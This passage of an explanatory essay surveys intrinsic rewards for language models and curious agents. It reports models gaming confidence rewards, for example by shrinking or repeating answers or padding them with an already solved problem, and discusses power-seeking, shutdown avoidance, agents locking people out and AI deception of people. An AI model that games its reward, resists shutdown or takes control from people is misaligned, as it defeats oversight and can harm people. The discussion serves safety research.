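In another experiment, a model was trained on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarded for low uncertainty. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's preference for its original answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

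On about 17,000 problems, rewarding the most common answer at first worked as well as rewarding correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the training settings for five internal rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

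*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in code. Rewarding certainty helped early in training, but between steps 10 and 100, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. With the standard comparison method, answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens. The models rewarded for certainty also became more repetitive and confident without getting better at solving problems.

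Zhao and colleagues had seen a different trick when they used a frozen copy of the original model to measure self-certainty. After about 100 steps, the model began adding an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its average certainty, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used the current model to measure self-certainty instead, and they concluded that this prevents such tricks. Longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that it only delays the decline.

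A language model rewarded for confidence is in much the same position as a surprise minimizer in a stable world. Its reward depends on text that, except for the question, it writes itself. Nothing outside disturbs that text, so the model can become more certain by writing something easier to predict.

### When internal rewards still help

He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In one test they chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet scores on other mathematics tests improved. They think that training on so few problems mainly changes the model's behaviour on those problems, and that greater confidence can still help elsewhere if the model's most common answers there are right.

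This fits the results of *TTRL*, which trained models on the test questions without showing them the solutions. The trained models could do better than the original models' majority votes. Such training can make a model use its knowledge more reliably, which may be enough for developers who want better answers to a small set of questions.

Among seven models, those that collapsed later under majority voting also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues suggest using the training step at which a model collapses to choose models for further training, since finding it requires no correct answers and took less than a fifth as many tokens as training each model fully. If their explanation is right, this step measures how well a model's confidence already matched the truth, and the benefit of the internal reward depends mainly on what the model learned before.

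Researchers have tried to make the rewards more reliable. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between answers at several levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier internal rewards. Wang and colleagues update the model less on questions where its answers disagree. Their method matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it deals only with errors from small samples, so it can't correct a model that consistently prefers a wrong answer.

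Correcting such a model takes outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools before counting the votes, so a popular wrong answer can lose. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model checked its own work on a puzzle about reaching a target number using arithmetic. Solutions are easier to check than to find. The model learned to exploit its own checks at first, and the rewards became less accurate around step 200. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model solved kept rising. Self-checking worked much better than rewarding low uncertainty, probably because arithmetic gives the same result however confident the model is.

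### Learning from text that people wrote

Other language models earn reward for predicting existing text, which is closer to compression progress. In *RLP* (2025), a model writes down some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. Its reward is the number of bits by which the reasoning improves the prediction:

r = log₂ p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log₂ p(next token | text so far)

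If the reasoning raises the probability of the correct token from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. The paper calls this information gain, although it measures the drop in the token's surprisal, not a change in beliefs about the world. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average score on eight mathematics and science tests by 19%.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler reward, given for predicting the next token correctly. It reports that predictions keep improving with more training compute.

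*Reinforcement Pre-Training* calls its reward intrinsic, while He and colleagues class it as external. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the formula contains no task score and uses only what the model observes, but the model can't change the text to make it easier to predict. Mittal and Gupta's sealed test set protects their reward from similar manipulation.

He et al. expect rewards of this kind to keep working for longer than rewards for confidence, because more text can always provide something new to learn. But the text also determines what the model learns. On a collection of chess games, *RLP*'s formula would reward reasoning about chess. A developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics still has to include mathematics in the documents, even though the reward formula doesn't need to mention it.

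## What such a reward would mean for people

The developer of a language model can steer it by choosing its training data, but an agent that acts in the world for an intrinsic reward chooses its own data, and people would be among the things it could study or control. A canonical reward wouldn't make the agent safe, because the formula need not mention people. Some researchers and entrepreneurs nevertheless expect curious machines to protect us because we are interesting.

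### The case for curious machines

In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit (reprinted in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*), Schmidhuber wrote that there is probably no lasting way to control curious systems much smarter than people. He still hoped that their goals would rarely conflict with ours. One reason he has given elsewhere is that such systems will find people interesting. In the 2024 talk *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization. In Tim Scarfe's 2025 interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he argued that this fascination would motivate them to protect life.

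*Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a simple version of the hope. Suppose a superintelligent AI's only goal is to find simple explanations for everything it has seen. People produce science and art, both of which Schmidhuber connects with simplicity, so the AI should see them as natural allies.

Schmidhuber's second argument relies on the machines losing interest. In a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life, but "Once they understand it, they lose interest." They would then care mostly about each other. He had already made this argument on Reddit, where he compared people to ants, of which we exterminate only the few that invade our homes. He sees little reason for advanced robots to fight us over resources, because most matter and energy is in space and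 the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Elon Musk makes a similar case for curiosity. When he presented his company xAI in 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to know how humanity develops, and that a planet with people on it is more interesting than one with only rocks. Eliminating humanity, he said, would let the AI build only a few more robots, and it would lose everything it could have learned by watching us. He describes this as probable, not certain.

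### Would the interest last?

Schmidhuber's remark about losing interest follows from his own formula for any fixed subject. Once an agent has found the shortest description it can of how cells work, or of how the first computers came about, those facts bring no more compression progress. Musk's argument is stronger on this point because people keep doing new things. But an agent much smarter than us might predict most of what we do, and some of the rest would be noise to it.

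People would also have to compete with other sources of reward. By Schmidhuber's estimate, a person takes in about 100,000 bits per second, so eight billion people take in about 8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second. If a machine could produce and store one encrypted bit using ten trillionths of a joule, it could match that rate with about 8 kilowatts, the power of three or four electric kettles. As with the encrypted stream described earlier, nearly all of the machine's bits would become compression progress once it revealed the key. An agent could get more bits from people by recording more than they perceive, for instance by tracking their cells, but it could also get more by building more machines.

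Musk's point that the AI would gain only a few more robots depends on how its reward grows with its resources. Suppose people use one billionth of the available resources. If the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the agent's resources, taking our share adds only about 1.4 billionths of a bit, so even a slight interest in us would outweigh it. If the reward is proportional to resources, as it roughly is with encrypted streams, taking our share adds as much reward as taking any other billionth. The agent would then keep us only if we yielded more reward than the machines it could build in our place.

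An information seeker is closer to the first case, because it gains little from an encrypted stream and learns less and less from repeated experiments on the same thing. The hopeful argument is therefore stronger for information gain than for compression progress.

Patel objected that an AI could turn us into something more interesting. Musk replied that many copies of the same robot would add little, but Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million different kinds. The AI could also simulate societies and repeat their history under different conditions. It would need to compare these simulations with real people to check their accuracy. That is a good reason to keep some of us, though it weakens as the simulations improve.

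### Interest in people and concern for them

An agent can study people without caring how they feel. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber compares teaching values to an AI with raising children, whom we let explore the world but punish when they burn ants with a lens. A child who does this may well be curious about ants, but it learns kindness from its parents, and curiosity alone might have led it to burn more ants.

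Information gain can favour harmful experiments. Suppose an agent has two equally likely theories of how people behave in a famine, and both make the same predictions while food is plentiful. Watching well-fed people then yields no information about which theory is right. If the theories make clearly different predictions about a famine, causing a famine yields 1 bit, and the formula subtracts nothing for the hunger.

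One reply is that an agent can't learn how free societies develop if it keeps interfering with them. Human extinction would also end a line of research, and Orseau and colleagues showed that their information-seeking agent avoids traps that would leave it little to learn. These are serious reasons for such an agent to preserve humanity, but it could still leave one population alone and experiment on the others.

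Patel raised the comparison with chimpanzees, noting that people have learned about the universe without trying to expand chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for them. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he had said that other primates ended up in small habitats, cages and zoos, and called this "one possible outcome for us". He also told Patel that people won't control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. He said he would remind xAI's chatbot Grok to "expand human consciousness", a reminder that would be unnecessary if curiosity alone made Grok do this.

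Seeking the truth doesn't make an agent honest with people either. Patel noted that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries in physics. Musk replied that people trapped in a system don't necessarily believe in it. He would train AIs by testing their designs against reality, since a design that gets the physics wrong will fail. But as Patel said, an AI could get the physics right and still lie to us about what it had done.

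Schmidhuber's argument from indifference has a different weakness, because an indifferent agent can still harm us. We don't hate ants, but we build roads over their nests. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could darken the Earth without taking any interest in it. Leaving us our sunlight would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but an indifferent agent has no reason to give up even that.

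In StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), a podcast transcript from July, he gives another reason for hope. When agents can solve a task only by working together, each has a selfish reason to help the others, even to care for them when they are sick. He considers altruism a natural result of this. The argument works as long as the agents need each other. Suppose a machine gives up 1 unit of reward to help a person. It gains overall if the person's later work brings it 5 units, but loses if the work brings only half a unit. Schmidhuber also stands by his earlier prediction that people who choose to stay human will not be major decision makers. If he is right, we may have less and less to offer machines in return for their help.

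Friston and colleagues also base their hopes on cooperation. In 2022 they proposed a "shared intelligence", a network of people and machines that all use active inference, exchange their beliefs and learn to take each other's perspectives. People would take part in this network, not just be studied by machines. Sharing beliefs could prevent many misunderstandings, but two agents who agree about where the last loaf of bread is can still both want it. Since shared beliefs don't give everyone the same preferences, someone still has to choose what the machines prefer.

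### Power as a means and as a goal

An agent may also harm people by taking control of things they need. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of environments, keeping options open is best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room it can never leave. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can enter any of three other rooms and stay there. Each of the four rooms has a different reward, and the agent cares only about the long run.

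For any assignment of rewards in which the left room is best, swapping its reward with that of each room on the right gives three assignments in which the right door is better. The agent should therefore choose the right door under three quarters of all assignments. Being switched off is like going through the left door, since it leaves the agent with only one possible future. Most goals, including ones that have nothing to do with survival, therefore give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

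We can't infer from this result how likely a real agent is to seek power. The result gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while developers choose rewards deliberately. It also describes agents that act optimally, which trained agents may not do. It applies most directly to fixed rewards for states, whereas a curious agent's reward changes as it learns. Still, an agent that wants to keep learning has an obvious reason to stay switched on and acquire better instruments.

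An agent with an ordinary goal values power only as a means to that goal, so it gives up its options when it enters the best room. An empowerment agent values only power, so it would stay in the hall, where it has 2 bits of empowerment because it can remain there or enter any of three rooms. In each room it would have none.

Hayashi and Takahashi make the same distinction. If two regions offer equal immediate reward, an agent that cares only about that reward may be indifferent, while an empowerment agent prefers the one where it has more control. They warn that this preference could lead to manipulation or exploitation. Their argument that AIXI maximizes empowerment fails, but their warning applies to any agent rewarded for empowerment.

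People can reduce an agent's empowerment just by making choices. In the earlier example, a faulty circuit cut the empowerment of an agent with four lamp buttons from 2 bits to 0.45. A person who overrode the agent half the time, in ways it couldn't predict, would have the same effect, so the agent would gain 1.55 bits by locking the person out.

How much power such an agent seeks depends on its sensors and its horizon. An agent that perceives only four lamps can have at most 2 bits of empowerment, so it has no reason to take over a factory unless the factory threatens its control of the lamps. A designer could therefore limit the agent's power-seeking by restricting its sensors and shortening its horizon, but this would also make the agent less capable.

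### Rewarding an assistant for people's control

A designer can also reward an assistant for the empowerment of the person it serves, calculated from the person's actions and perceptions instead of the assistant's. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. If the person is at the panel with the faulty circuit, the assistant can repair the circuit and raise their empowerment from 0.45 bits to 2. The assistant also has a reason not to press the buttons itself, because its unpredictable choices would interfere with the person's.

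In 2025, Evan Ellis and colleagues used this idea to train a coding assistant that fills in predictable text and leaves the important decisions to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and a programmer can easily reject a bad suggestion.

An assistant that empowers one person may take power away from another. If two people share the four lamps, the assistant can increase one person's control by locking the other out. In 2025, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found this problem in small simulated worlds. Assistants that maximized their user's empowerment could greatly reduce a bystander's influence and reward. Maximizing the two people's empowerment jointly helped the bystander but left the user with less reward. The designer therefore has to decide whose empowerment counts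 and how much.

Even for one person, more options are not always better. Someone who sells a house or makes a binding promise deliberately gives up options, and an assistant that looked far enough ahead might try to stop them. Empowerment also counts harmful options, so an assistant could increase a small child's empowerment by unlocking the medicine cabinet.

### Curiosity as one component

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the simplest reward for a powerful general AI would combine curiosity with a drive to pay attention to people, including their language. Without the second drive, he argues, an agent might keep finding new patterns by studying the colours of pebbles or running Rule 110, the simple row of cells from the compression experiments. He thinks people have innate mechanisms for noticing faces and speech, which direct a child's curiosity towards other people.

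An agent can pay attention to people without caring about them. Byrnes notes that some sociopaths understand honour very well but aren't motivated by it. He thinks altruism requires further built-in drives, and that an agent without them could still be capable enough to invent a better solar cell. Developers would therefore have to add these drives deliberately, and he worries that they won't know how.

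In a debate with Byrnes, a supporter of empowerment argued that rewarding control over the future would avoid the Rule 110 problem. This isn't clear, because an agent that chooses the starting pattern also controls what appears later. The supporter did agree that an agent driven only by curiosity and empowerment would be powerful but lack human values, and that designers should never build one.

Byrnes's combination would have to refer to people, and its designer would have to choose how strong each drive is, so it couldn't be canonical. But it would give the agent a reason to pay attention to people even after other things became more interesting.
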